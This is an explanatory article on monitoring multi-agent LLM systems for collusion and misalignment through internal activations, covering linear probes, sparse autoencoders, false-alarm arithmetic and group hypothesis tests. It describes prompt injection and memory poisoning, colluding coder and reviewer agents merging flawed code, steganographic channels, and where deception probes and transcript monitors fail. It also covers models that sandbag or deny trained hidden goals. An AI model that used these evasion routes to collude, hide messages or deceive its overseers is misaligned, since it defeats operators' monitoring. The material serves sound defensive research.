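# Detecting misalignment between LLM agents from their internal activations

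## What misalignment between agents is and how a monitor reads activations

A multi-agent system is a group of large language model (LLM) instances that work on one task together. Each instance, or agent, has its own role and its own context (the text it has received and written so far), and the agents exchange messages. Developers use these systems to write software, negotiate and reach joint decisions. Inter-agent misalignment is any case in which one agent acts, deliberately or not, against the intent of another agent or of the operator who set up the group. Several research groups have tested whether a monitor can detect this misalignment from the agents' messages and from their activations, which are the vectors of numbers that a model computes while it reads and writes text.

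### Three ways to merge bad code

In an example pipeline of three agents, a planner turns a feature request into a specification, a coder implements it, and a reviewer decides whether to merge the code. The specification says that every database query must pass through a function that neutralises hostile input. The coder submits code that pastes the user's text straight into the query, and the reviewer approves it. The application now has an SQL injection vulnerability, which lets a visitor run commands on the database.

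The coder may have misunderstood "clean the input" to mean trimming blank spaces, trimmed them, and reported the step as done. This is a coordination failure, which is common in ordinary runs. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) describes a run in which a coder wrote a time of day into a scheduler field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The tester should have caught the mistake by checking the format first.

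The coder may instead have been compromised, meaning that it obeyed an attacker. While looking up how to write the query, it fetched a web page where someone had hidden an instruction to skip the cleaning function. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an agent can be compromised. In a direct prompt injection, a malicious user writes the instruction into the request. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in a source the agent consults, such as a web page. In memory poisoning, the attacker corrupts the store from which the agent retrieves its knowledge.

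The third possibility is collusion. The coder and the reviewer agreed, over a channel the planner does not read, that the reviewer would approve the code. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tests a very similar case. A board of agents reviews a proposed code change that hides a flaw (an SQL injection, a missing access check, a password in the source). The colluding members have a private motive for approving it and a cover story that sounds like a reasonable engineering trade-off.

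The merged code can be identical in all three cases, but the repair differs. A clearer specification helps against the misunderstanding, and removing the planted text helps against the attack. In both of those cases the reviewer is honest and might have caught the fault, whereas under collusion the reviewer is part of the problem.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) says that a subgroup of two or more agents colludes when all its members have communicated and each then takes an action that the operator classes as harmful. The communication can be direct, through intermediaries or by observing each other's past actions. An earlier definition by Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) relied on the utility each agent gains or loses, but Rose and colleagues drop utility because it is unclear whether LLMs have consistent preferences.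 They also give a stricter definition, which requires that the messages caused the agents' actions, but set it aside for practical use because checking it means running the group again without the messages.

The looser version does not by itself distinguish collusion from coordination failure, because a coder and a reviewer who honestly talk each other into merging bad code also seem to satisfy it. In most experiments, a researcher avoids this problem by writing a private text, the collusion instruction, that tells chosen agents to collude. This identifies the colluders, but it also makes them resemble compromised agents, because both act on text that someone else put into their context.

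### The category of the same name in the MAST taxonomy

"Inter-agent misalignment" also has a narrower use. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) use it for one of the three categories in their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST); the other two are system design issues and task verification. According to the paper's conference version, they derived 14 failure modes from a close analysis of 150 runs, on which the human annotators reached an agreement of κ = 0.88 (1 would be perfect). An LLM did most of the labelling for the full set of 1,642 runs. These come from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which agents take roles much like those of the planner, coder and reviewer above.

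Six of the 14 modes belong to the category. The table's last column lists the attacks that Solomon and colleagues associate with each mode.

| Mode | What happens | Share of recorded failures | Attacks that can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its stated reasoning | 13.2% | Memory poisoning |
| Task derailment | The work moves away from the intended goal | 7.40% | Direct and indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning |
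| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on an unclear instruction | 6.80% | None listed |
| Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts and loses its context | 2.20% | Indirect prompt injection |
| Ignored input from another agent | An agent disregards what a colleague contributed | 1.90% | Direct and indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning |
| Information withholding | An agent does not pass on data that others need | 0.85% | Direct and indirect prompt injection |

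Together the six make up about 32% of the recorded failures. Most are errors without hostile intent. Even "information withholding", despite its name, means only that the data did not reach the agent that needed it. Ishfaq and Melo searched runs labelled with this category for cases where one agent had clearly failed to take account of what another knew. They set aside 258 of the 423 runs in their first inventory because the "colleague" was a proxy that only executed code, so the trouble lay in the protocol between a model and a tool. They then examined 242 runs from other frameworks in full, and 39 met their criteria. The criteria are strict, so 39 is probably an undercount of genuine misunderstandings, but very little in this material looks like one agent working against another.

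The table also shows why the category is a poor target for a monitor meant to find hostile agents. MAST labels describe symptoms, so task derailment gets the same label regardless of its cause, which can be a hallucination, a planted web page or a poisoned memory. The symptoms also depend on the architecture. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace, and that conversation reset, for example, does not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

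Breakdowns are also too common to serve as a warning sign of misalignment. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9% of 3,211 failed debates between agents. Agents settled on an answer too early, ignored corrections, or let a correct minority answer disappear. But 91.2% of a comparison set of 500 successful debates also contained at least one error. From outside, a group that converges on a wrong answer despite a correct member's objections looks much like one steered by a hidden coalition, and the detector has to tell them apart.

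### Activations, layers and token positions

An LLM processes text in tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. For every token, it computes a vector of several thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and a monitor usually reads activations from it at a fixed layer and token position.

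At each layer the model can also draw on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector at the end of the reviewer's message can therefore carry traces of the whole message and everything before it in the reviewer's context, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the coder's submission and any private note. Mohsin and Rahman express this by writing the activation as a function of the context, the agent's own text and the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training).

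A model with 40 layers that writes a message of 500 tokens produces 20,000 of these vectors, so the designer of a monitor has to choose which to read. Mohsin and Rahman record only the last token of each public message, at layers 16, 18 and 20 of the 40 in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. Rose and colleagues read each agent just after its initial prompt and again at the end of the period. Others average over tokens. Researchers prefer middle layers because studies have repeatedly found that abstract properties of a text are easiest to read there. The choice of token is largely convention, but it still matters because a signal that is strong for a few words in the middle of a message may have faded by the last token, and averaging dilutes it.

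### How a linear probe turns activations into a score

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as deception, from activations. Mohsin and Rahman's recipe is typical. They run many simulated group discussions in which they know who is colluding, record the activation for each message, and label the message positive if a colluder wrote it and negative otherwise. They then standardise the activations: for each of the several thousand coordinates they subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that a coordinate with naturally large values does not dominate. Call the result $x$. Logistic regression models the probability that the message is positive as

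$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is high for the positive messages and low for the negative ones. Because colluders' messages are the minority, the fit gives the two classes equal total weight.

What the monitor keeps is the vector $w$, which Mohsin and Rahman scale to length one. It is a direction in activation space, the one along which the two classes separate best. The score of a new message is the distance its activation reaches along that direction, averaged over the three layers:

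$$s = \frac{1}{3}\left(w_{16} \cdot x_{16} + w_{18} \cdot x_{18} + w_{20} \cdot x_{20}\right)$$

A raw probe score has no natural unit, so the mean score of harmless messages is subtracted from it and the result is divided by the standard deviation of those scores. A value of 3 then means three standard deviations above the mean for harmless messages. Each discussion is scored only with probes that were not trained on its scenario or its wording of the instructions, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising either.

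This procedure does not specify which property the probe should detect. If the colluders in the training set all had longer prompts than the honest agents, the direction could encode prompt length and still separate the classes perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman make the general point that a probe picks up whatever differs between the two groups it was trained on. In most collusion experiments, the colluders both received an instruction to collude and followed it, so they differ from the other agents in at least two ways. The main dispute about these monitors is over which of these two differences the probe detects.

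An anomaly detector needs fewer labels. It summarises the activations of normal messages and flags an agent whose activations lie far from them. Mohsin and Rahman re-implemented AcMAS, a published detector of this kind, and compared each message with the average of 100 normal ones. They used labelled attacks only to choose how far from that average a message must be to raise an alarm. Such a detector can in principle flag an attack that nobody foresaw, but it can also flag a harmless agent with an unusual job.

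### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

The individual coordinates of an activation rarely mean anything that a person could name, because the model spreads each concept over many coordinates and lets concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites the activation $h$ as a long list $f$ of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from the list. In the standard form,

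$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are matrices that the SAE learns, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant vectors that it learns with them. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

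The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises every active entry, so the SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation from few active entries. Some newer variants instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. Each entry $f_k$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the feature contributes to the activation.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, mainly study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which turns broadly harmful after training on bad financial advice. They read its activations with a ready-made SAE on the output of its 20th layer block. They repeated the whole procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Even their smallest SAEs have more than 60,000 features. To find the relevant ones, they average each feature over the tokens of a set of test prompts and list those that changed most between the original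 and the harmful model.

A feature can change along with the behaviour without contributing to it, so they test each candidate on the list in two ways. They add its direction to the original model's activations and check whether harmful answers become more frequent, then subtract it from the harmful model's activations and check whether they become rarer. They keep only the features that pass both tests. A monitor that only reads a feature's activation doesn't show whether the feature contributes to the behaviour.

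The main advantage of an SAE over a probe is that training it requires no labelled examples of collusion. Labels are still needed later, to choose which of the 60,000 features to monitor. A feature's name is usually a summary, often written by another LLM, of the passages that activate it most strongly, so a feature named "secret agreement" may actually respond to spy novels.

### AUROC, and why recall at 1% false alarms is the harder test

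Probes, anomaly detectors and SAE features each produce a score for a run. Most papers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well this score separates bad runs from harmless ones. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose there are 10 bad runs and 100 harmless ones, which makes 1,000 pairs of one bad and one harmless run. Detector A ranks five of the bad runs above every harmless run, and each of the other five above 60 harmless runs. It orders 500 + 300 = 800 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.80. Detector B ranks each of the ten bad runs above 80 harmless ones, so it also orders 800 pairs correctly and has the same AUROC.

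At a threshold where 1% of harmless runs (here, one run) raise a false alarm, detector A catches five of the ten bad runs, a recall of 50%. Detector B has zero recall at that threshold because 20 harmless runs score higher than every bad one, so it can't catch any bad runs without also raising 20 false alarms.

An operator needs a low false-alarm rate because bad runs are rare. If 10 runs in 10,000 involve collusion, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms. Detector A catches five of the 10 colluding runs, so someone has to review about 105 cases to find them. AUROC and the share of collusion caught at a 1% false-alarm rate can rank real detectors in opposite orders. In Mohsin and Rahman's committee test, a simple classifier of word frequencies had a lower AUROC than a probe that followed a published recipe (0.68 against 0.78), but at 1% false alarms it caught 20% of the collusion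 attempts and the probe caught 6%.

The stricter measure, recall at a low false-alarm rate, needs a lot of harmless data. Mohsin and Rahman point out that with 1,900 harmless episodes, a 1% rate allows 19 false alarms, which is enough to set a fairly stable threshold. For a 0.1% rate they enlarged the set to 3,894 episodes, which still allowed only four. On a benchmark with 50 harmless runs, one false alarm is a 2% rate, so recall at 1% is recall at zero false alarms.

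### What activations add to the transcript, and who can read them

A transcript monitor reads only what the agents write. Solomon and colleagues built a system that is close to this type and doesn't use the model's internal activations. It logs every model call and tool use, converts the agents' outputs into numerical summaries of their meaning, adds measurements such as duration and token count, and flags runs that deviate from the normal pattern.

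Suppose the reviewer writes "Tests pass, looks fine, merging." It may have honestly missed the flaw, or it may have agreed to overlook it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle as a proposition. If two runs leave the same record but the system has departed from its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly, and adding more monitors of the same record does not help. A transcript monitor therefore cannot be certain about every run, but it can still do well on average wherever colluders tend to write differently from honest agents. Colluders that use steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, aim to remove that difference.

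A monitor can use activations to tell the two reviewers apart because only one has a secret agreement in its context. The same model generally produces different activations for an identical sentence when the context differs. In principle, a monitor can also detect a goal that the model learned in training and that no prompt mentions.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of activations. Whoever records an agent's activations is running the model, so they would normally have all the text that went into it, including private messages. In Mohsin and Rahman's setup, the monitor receives the public messages and the activations but not the system prompts or the private channel, so the activations can reveal more than they would to an operator who logs and reads everything. For that operator, activations have an advantage only in detecting hidden meanings that nobody can decode from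 the messages, goals in the weights, and whether an agent intends to follow an instruction it received.

Reading activations requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal computation while it runs. An operator who hosts an open-weight model has it, and so does a company that runs its own model. A customer who calls a closed model over the internet ordinarily gets only text back. Accordingly, Rose and colleagues used four open-weight models, and Mohsin and Rahman worked mainly with Qwen3-14B, which is also open-weight. A probe is also specific to its model, because the coordinates of one model's activations do not correspond to those of another. If the planner, the coder and the reviewer come from three different companies, each company could at best probe its own agent, and somebody would still have to combine the three scores.

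## Why misalignment between agents is harder to detect than failure in one model

Researchers who monitor groups of agents usually start from a probe that detects deception by a single model. That probe performs very well in some tests and close to chance in others, and monitoring a group adds seven more difficulties.

### What a deception probe achieves on one model

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained the probe that much later work uses as its baseline. They told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, then inserted the same true statement as its reply in both cases, so each pair differs only in the instruction and the training data contains no actual lie. They ignored the last five tokens of each statement, because up to that point the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely.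 They found the probe's direction by logistic regression on the activations after layer 22 of 80, and averaged the probe's output over the tokens of a reply to score it.

The probe was tested on replies that the model wrote itself. In one set, the model plays a character with a reason to lie (AUROC 0.964). In another, it has traded on inside information and reports the trade to its manager (0.999), and in a follow-up the manager asks directly whether it knew that information (0.974). In the last set, its instructions tell it to answer certain dangerous science questions wrongly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging (0.983). At a threshold that flagged 1% of replies to everyday requests, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

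The recall figure is easier to achieve than it looks, because the threshold was set on everyday requests unrelated to deception, and many honest replies in the test scenarios also scored above it. The AUROC, by contrast, compares deceptive replies with honest ones from the same scenario. Recall also fell to almost zero on both trading sets when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read the activations two layers later. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the threshold differently from the method described in the original paper. Correcting this lowered recall on the role-play set from 96% to 73.2%.

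### Where later tests found these probes to fail

Cooney and colleagues report that the standard probe performed near chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a benchmark Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran the standard recipe on Gemma 2 9B over ten sets of deceptive and honest replies, some of them from that benchmark. The mean AUROC was 0.689. On a set where pressure pushes the model to contradict facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, so the honest replies usually scored higher than the lies. But probes they trained and tested on the same set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained information that the direction learned from the instruction pairs did not capture.

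Lies that come from training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hold a hidden belief or habit, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, for which 0.5 is chance. The standard probe's median fell from 0.85 on lies requested in a prompt to 0.52 on trained lies. Their own probe, which reads the model's yes or no answer to the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. An LLM that read the models' private reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief, which favours this method.

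The newest results are much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and trained probes that combine many layers and tokens. On agents with a secret side task in two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, their best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. They also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and on five of the eight the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. But measuring how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no" when asked about its honesty worked about as well there, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

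It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from variety in the training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes the probes' fragility to narrow training data, and got an AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen writing styles after adding styles to the training set. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned whole models to report whether they had lied, instead of training probes. The AUROC was 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data but 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, and mixing in more datasets did not help. They used about 5,000 examples for each group of lies, a small fraction of what Hollinsworth and colleagues had, so scale may account for part of the disagreement.

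Each of these tests scores a single model, usually against its own statements or its own task. The difficulties below arise when correct behaviour depends on another agent.

### Each agent can look normal while the group goes wrong

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, describes a team of a planner, an executor and a verifier that may make 20 command runs in total. Each agent has good reasons for every run it makes, yet the team spends about three times its budget. If $r_i$ is the number of runs agent $i$ makes, the rule is

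$$r_1 + r_2 + r_3 \leq 20$$

and no single $r_i$ shows whether the team has broken it. A probe on the executor would find an agent that is honestly doing its job.

Heng also describes the general problem, in which agents' partial views of a project agree wherever they overlap, but no possible state of the whole project would produce all of them. Suppose three agents record the length of one beam in metres, millimetres and inches, and one of them divides by 25 instead of 25.4 to get inches. One metre becomes 1,000 millimetres, then 40 inches, then 1.016 metres. The wrong factor looks plausible by itself, and only converting all the way back to metres exposes it. In an experiment where agents with separate views merged naming schemes, 9 of 40 merges contained such a conflict. Checking pairs of agents detected none of them, while checking the whole network removed all nine.

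These teams were honest, but colluders can exploit the same gap. For example, two supplier agents could take turns submitting the low bid. Each bids high about half the time, as an honest supplier with varying costs might, but they collude by never bidding low together. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Makins and colleagues (2026) in which an attack split across several model instances got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. With $n$ agents there are $2^n - n - 1$ possible coalitions of two or more, or 26 for five agents and over a million for 20.

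A monitor could combine the agents' scores into a test for the whole group. Colluders who made an explicit agreement each have it in their context, so each may also look abnormal individually. That wouldn't help with suppliers who fell into the pattern by reacting to each other's prices. For a rule like the budget, a hard limit in software is probably better than a monitor. In Heng's experiment, the team overspent in all five trials, and in four of five when it could see the running total. It never overspent when the software refused the 21st run. Five trials per condition is very few, but a hard limit in software needs little statistical support.

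### The violated intent may belong to another agent

A lie detector looks for a conflict between what a model says and what it believes, and both are inside the same network. In a group of agents, the agent being probed may violate an intent that exists only in the planner's context or in the operator's mind.

Heng's central theorem helps to say when this is fatal. Call $\Omega(x)$ everything the agent sees when the world is in state $x$, and $C(x)$ the actions that are valid in that state. An agent can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every observation $y$,

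$$\bigcap_{x \,:\, \Omega(x) = y} C(x) \neq \emptyset$$

An agent can be sure of succeeding only if all the worlds that look the same to it share at least one valid action. If $k$ worlds look the same and no action is valid in two of them, the best possible success rate is $1/k$. Heng tested this with a shared parameter that three teams kept changing. A model that saw the last change solved all 40 tasks. When Heng hid that change, the model solved 12 to 17, and guessing would solve about 13. Longer reasoning, extra reviewer roles and majority votes did not significantly help.

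The same limit applies to probes. In the SQL example, the coder reads "clean the input" in the same context whether the planner meant trimming blank spaces or neutralising hostile text. Its activations are therefore the same in both cases, so no probe on the coder can tell whether it followed the planner's instruction or violated it. The monitor needs another source of information, such as the planner's activations or the operator's statement of what was meant.

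Deliberate misalignment is less difficult to detect. A coder that hides a flaw from the reviewer needs some knowledge of what the reviewer would object to, and a probe could in principle detect that knowledge. Even then, the knowledge may be absent from the activations when the probe reads them. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. Their probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this hidden goal to enterprise customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the persona active for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. The experiment involved a single model talking to a user, so it is only weak evidence about groups of agents. But one model often fills several roles in a group, and if it holds a goal as coder but not as reviewer,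 questioning it as reviewer will not reveal the goal.

### Reviewers and negotiators oppose other agents legitimately

An operator may want one agent to work against another. A reviewer is supposed to look for reasons to reject the coder's work, and a negotiator is supposed to keep its lowest acceptable price from the other side. A negotiator that conceals its price and a reviewer that conceals a known flaw both withhold information from another agent. Neither has to say anything false, and a lie detector scores only assertions, as Hopkins and colleagues point out. The difference is whether the operator authorised the concealment, which depends on the job the agent was given.

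Existing probes are bad at distinguishing permitted bluffing from misaligned deception. Natarajan and colleagues report that earlier work found the standard probe flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. A negotiator that bluffs within its mandate is close to role-play, so a probe trained on generic dishonesty would probably flag it often.

The best response is to define the forbidden behaviour more narrowly and train detectors to distinguish it from legitimate behaviour that looks similar. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompt pairs for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and evasion. Using the best pair for each test set raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose those pairs after seeing the results. A single pair chosen in advance for all the sets reached only 0.721. Hollinsworth and colleagues score an agent by adding a question after each step.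 A general question produced false positives on the long BashArena episodes, so they asked specifically whether the agent had taken actions toward a hidden side task. For groups of agents, Mohsin and Rahman include private coordination for an honest reason among the harmless cases.

A narrow definition has a cost, because the operator has to know in advance which misbehaviour to look for.

### Reading about deception changes an innocent agent's activations

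Much of what an agent in a group reads comes from other agents. If a colluder sends a message to an honest tester, the tester's activations contain traces of that message, even if the tester reports it to the operator.

In one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play cases, an employee who has exaggerated their part in a project admits it to a manager. The reply is honest, but the probe scored it at the very top of the range for everyday replies. They suspect that the probe responds partly to whether the scenario involves deception at all. A tester in a coding team that writes "the coder asked me to ignore the failing check" is in a similar position, so the monitor could give its highest score to the agent that is helping to expose the problem.

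Text planted by an attacker raises a similar problem. Mohsin and Rahman cite Kale and Vishwanath (2026), who found that probes for prompt injection mainly detect that an injection is present. Such a probe would flag every agent that opened the poisoned web page, including those that ignored the injected text.

Hollinsworth and colleagues partly correct for this by filling in the answer to their added question first as "Yes" and then as "No", and using the difference between the two probe scores. This cancels whatever the context adds equally to both scores. In a group, the monitor can also subtract the group's average score in each round, because all members read the same public messages. This second correction fails when only some agents read the message that disturbs the scores, and it removes part of the signal when most of the group is colluding.

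### Agents built on different models need separate detectors

Because a probe works only on the model it was trained for, Cooney and colleagues trained their detectors separately for each of 31 models, and again for every fine-tuned version. The same training method gave very uneven results. When models were prompted to lie, the standard probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on GLM-4.7 but only 0.64 on Qwen3-4B. The better method also varied by model. On Gemma 4 31B, the standard probe scored 0.95 and the "did you lie?" probe 0.68, but on Qwen3.5-122B the standard probe scored 0.86 and the "did you lie?" probe 0.92.

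Suppose the planner runs on GLM-4.7 and the reviewer on Qwen3-4B, and both score two standard deviations above their harmless average. The planner's score is likely to be much stronger evidence. To put the two on one scale, the operator can convert each score $s$ into a likelihood ratio,

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{deceptive})}{p(s \mid \text{harmless})}$$

with both densities estimated from runs of that particular model. This needs labelled runs for every model in the team. Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset makes the training side cheaper, because its labels depend only on the transcript and the same examples can serve for any open-weight model.

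The conversion doesn't help methods that compare activation vectors directly. Rose and colleagues compare agents' representations using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This measure is meaningless when the vectors come from different models.

### Covert text sets a limit on transcript monitors

Agents may also communicate in messages that nobody else can recognise as messages. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of ordinary messages in some setting, and $P_1$ the distribution of messages that carry hidden content. A transcript monitor raises an alarm on some set $A$ of texts. For every possible choice of $A$,

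$$P_1(A) - P_0(A) \leq d(P_0, P_1)$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. If the distributions are identical, $d$ is zero and recall cannot exceed the false-alarm rate. A monitor with 1% false alarms then catches at most 1% of the covert messages, however capable it is. Mohsin and Rahman cite Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) for the result that, in theory, agents can make covert messages impossible to spot from the text alone.

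The result covers only the text of the messages, not what the agents do afterwards. If a coalition gets a vulnerability merged, a security test may still find it in the code without decoding the messages. The limit also applies in full only when the two distributions match exactly, which real agents may not achieve.

Colluding agents can often avoid hiding messages in their public statements by saying little. In 57% of the collusion attempts that Mohsin and Rahman recorded, no colluder argued publicly for the coalition's preferred option before the vote. The best detector they could build from public positions caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. An operator who also logged the private channel would do better.

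The theorem doesn't constrain activation monitors, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect the hidden content, either.

### False alarms multiply with agents and rounds

A group of five agents that talks for four rounds produces 20 scores. If each score has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the scores are independent, the chance that a harmless episode raises at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

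A detector that looks strict on each message stops about 18% of harmless episodes, and 87% when episodes run for 40 rounds. Rose and colleagues similarly point out that a fixed threshold will eventually be crossed by chance if someone keeps checking it.

To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole episode at 1%, the rate for each score must satisfy $1 - (1 - q)^{20} = 0.01$, so $q \approx 0.0005$, or 0.05%. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, this raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.29 standard deviations above their mean. If a colluder's scores average 3 standard deviations above that mean, with the same spread, the monitor catches about 75% of its messages at the lower threshold and about 39% at the higher one. The loss over the whole episode is smaller because a colluder that speaks in four rounds gives the monitor four chances to catch it. If those four scores are independent,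 the monitor catches the colluder at least once 86% of the time at the higher threshold.

The scores are unlikely to be independent, though, because the agents often run on the same model, discuss the same case and read the same messages. An agent with a high score in one round will also tend to have a high score in the next. If all 20 scores always moved together, the episode's false-alarm rate would be 1%, the same as for a single score. With normal scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the rate is about 10%. The 18% is therefore too pessimistic, and a threshold based on independence would be stricter than necessary. But the remaining false alarms tend to involve several agents at once, as a coalition would.

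Averaging reverses the effect of correlation. The mean of 20 independent scores varies very little, so an operator who assumes independence can set a low threshold. If the scores actually have a correlation of 0.5, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gives about 24%.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate on whole episodes, as Mohsin and Rahman do. The operator takes the highest score in each harmless episode and sets the threshold so that 1% of these maxima exceed it. This accounts for the correlation without estimating it. The harmless episodes have to resemble those the monitor will later score. Mohsin and Rahman's false-alarm guarantee no longer held when the prompts were worded differently.

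### Which difficulties experiments have demonstrated

The limit on transcript monitors is proven and the growth in false alarms follows from arithmetic, but how much either matters depends on how well real agents disguise text and how strongly their scores correlate. Experiments on single models show that honest talk about deception can set off a probe, and that the same method of building detectors works much better on some models than on others. Heng showed that a team of agents can fail with no agent at fault, but studied only their behaviour, not their activations. The claim that probes will miss an intent held by another agent rests mostly on argument, and the cloud-provider model is the nearest evidence for it. False alarms on legitimate opponents are likely given the results on fiction and role-play, but groups that coordinate honestly provide a more direct test.

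## Combining the agents' scores into one test for the group

An operator who probes four agents gets four scores each round but makes one decision about whether to stop the group. A group statistic is a formula that combines those scores, or the agents' whole activation vectors, into a single number that the operator compares with a threshold. Much of the theory comes from HELIOS (Hidden-state Ensemble Lens for Identification Of Scheming), a framework by Rose and colleagues that treats collusion detection as hypothesis testing. Mohsin and Rahman adapted two further statistics that can be used without knowing how many agents collude.

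### Nobody colludes, or some unknown group does

Let $C$ be the set of agents that collude. The test decides between

$$H_0: C = \emptyset \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: C \neq \emptyset$$

without knowing who is in $C$. Raising an alarm when $H_0$ is true is a false alarm, and staying silent when $H_1$ is true is a miss. A test has level $\alpha$ if its false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$.

The two papers define coalitions slightly differently. Rose and colleagues require at least two members, which leaves 11 possible coalitions among four agents. Mohsin and Rahman allow a lone colluder but exclude coalitions of all four, which leaves 14. They also let collusion begin in any round.

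$H_0$ also covers many situations, because groups can be harmless in different ways. Besides honest private coordination, Mohsin and Rahman include groups whose members refuse an instruction to collude. A test has level $\alpha$ only if its false-alarm rate stays below $\alpha$ for every kind of harmless group, so a threshold set on ordinary discussions alone may be too low.

### The likelihood ratio, and why the best test depends on the coalition

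Suppose the operator suspects one particular group $G$, the coder and the reviewer. The likelihood ratio described earlier for a single agent's score extends to the scores $s$ of the whole group, with $p_G$ their density if that pair colludes and $p_0$ their density if nobody does:

$$\Lambda_G(s) = \frac{p_G(s)}{p_0(s)}$$

Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that thresholding this ratio gives the lowest miss rate of any test with the same false-alarm rate. The result requires both distributions to be known exactly.

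In the simplest model, scores are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, honest agents average 0, and colluders average $\delta$. The logarithm of the ratio is then

$$\log \Lambda_G(s) = \delta \sum_{i \in G} s_i - \frac{|G|\,\delta^2}{2}$$

If the coder and the reviewer are colluding, the best test adds their two scores and ignores the planner's. If the planner and the reviewer are colluding, the best test adds their scores instead. A uniformly most powerful test would miss the fewest cases of collusion, whichever agents were colluding. No such test exists in this simple model, because the best test for each coalition is essentially unique and differs between coalitions. For the general problem, Rose and colleagues say only that they know of no such test and think it likely that none exists, since the best test depends on how many agents give off a signal and how strong it is.

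There are two standard substitutes. The generalised likelihood ratio uses the best-fitting coalition, and the mixture ratio averages over all of them:

$$\Lambda_{\text{GLR}}(s) = \max_G \Lambda_G(s), \qquad \Lambda_{\text{mix}}(s) = \sum_G \pi(G)\, \Lambda_G(s)$$

The weights $\pi(G)$ add up to 1, and an operator with no prior suspicion can give all 11 coalitions the same weight. If $\delta$ is also unknown, the generalised ratio takes the maximum over $\delta$ as well.

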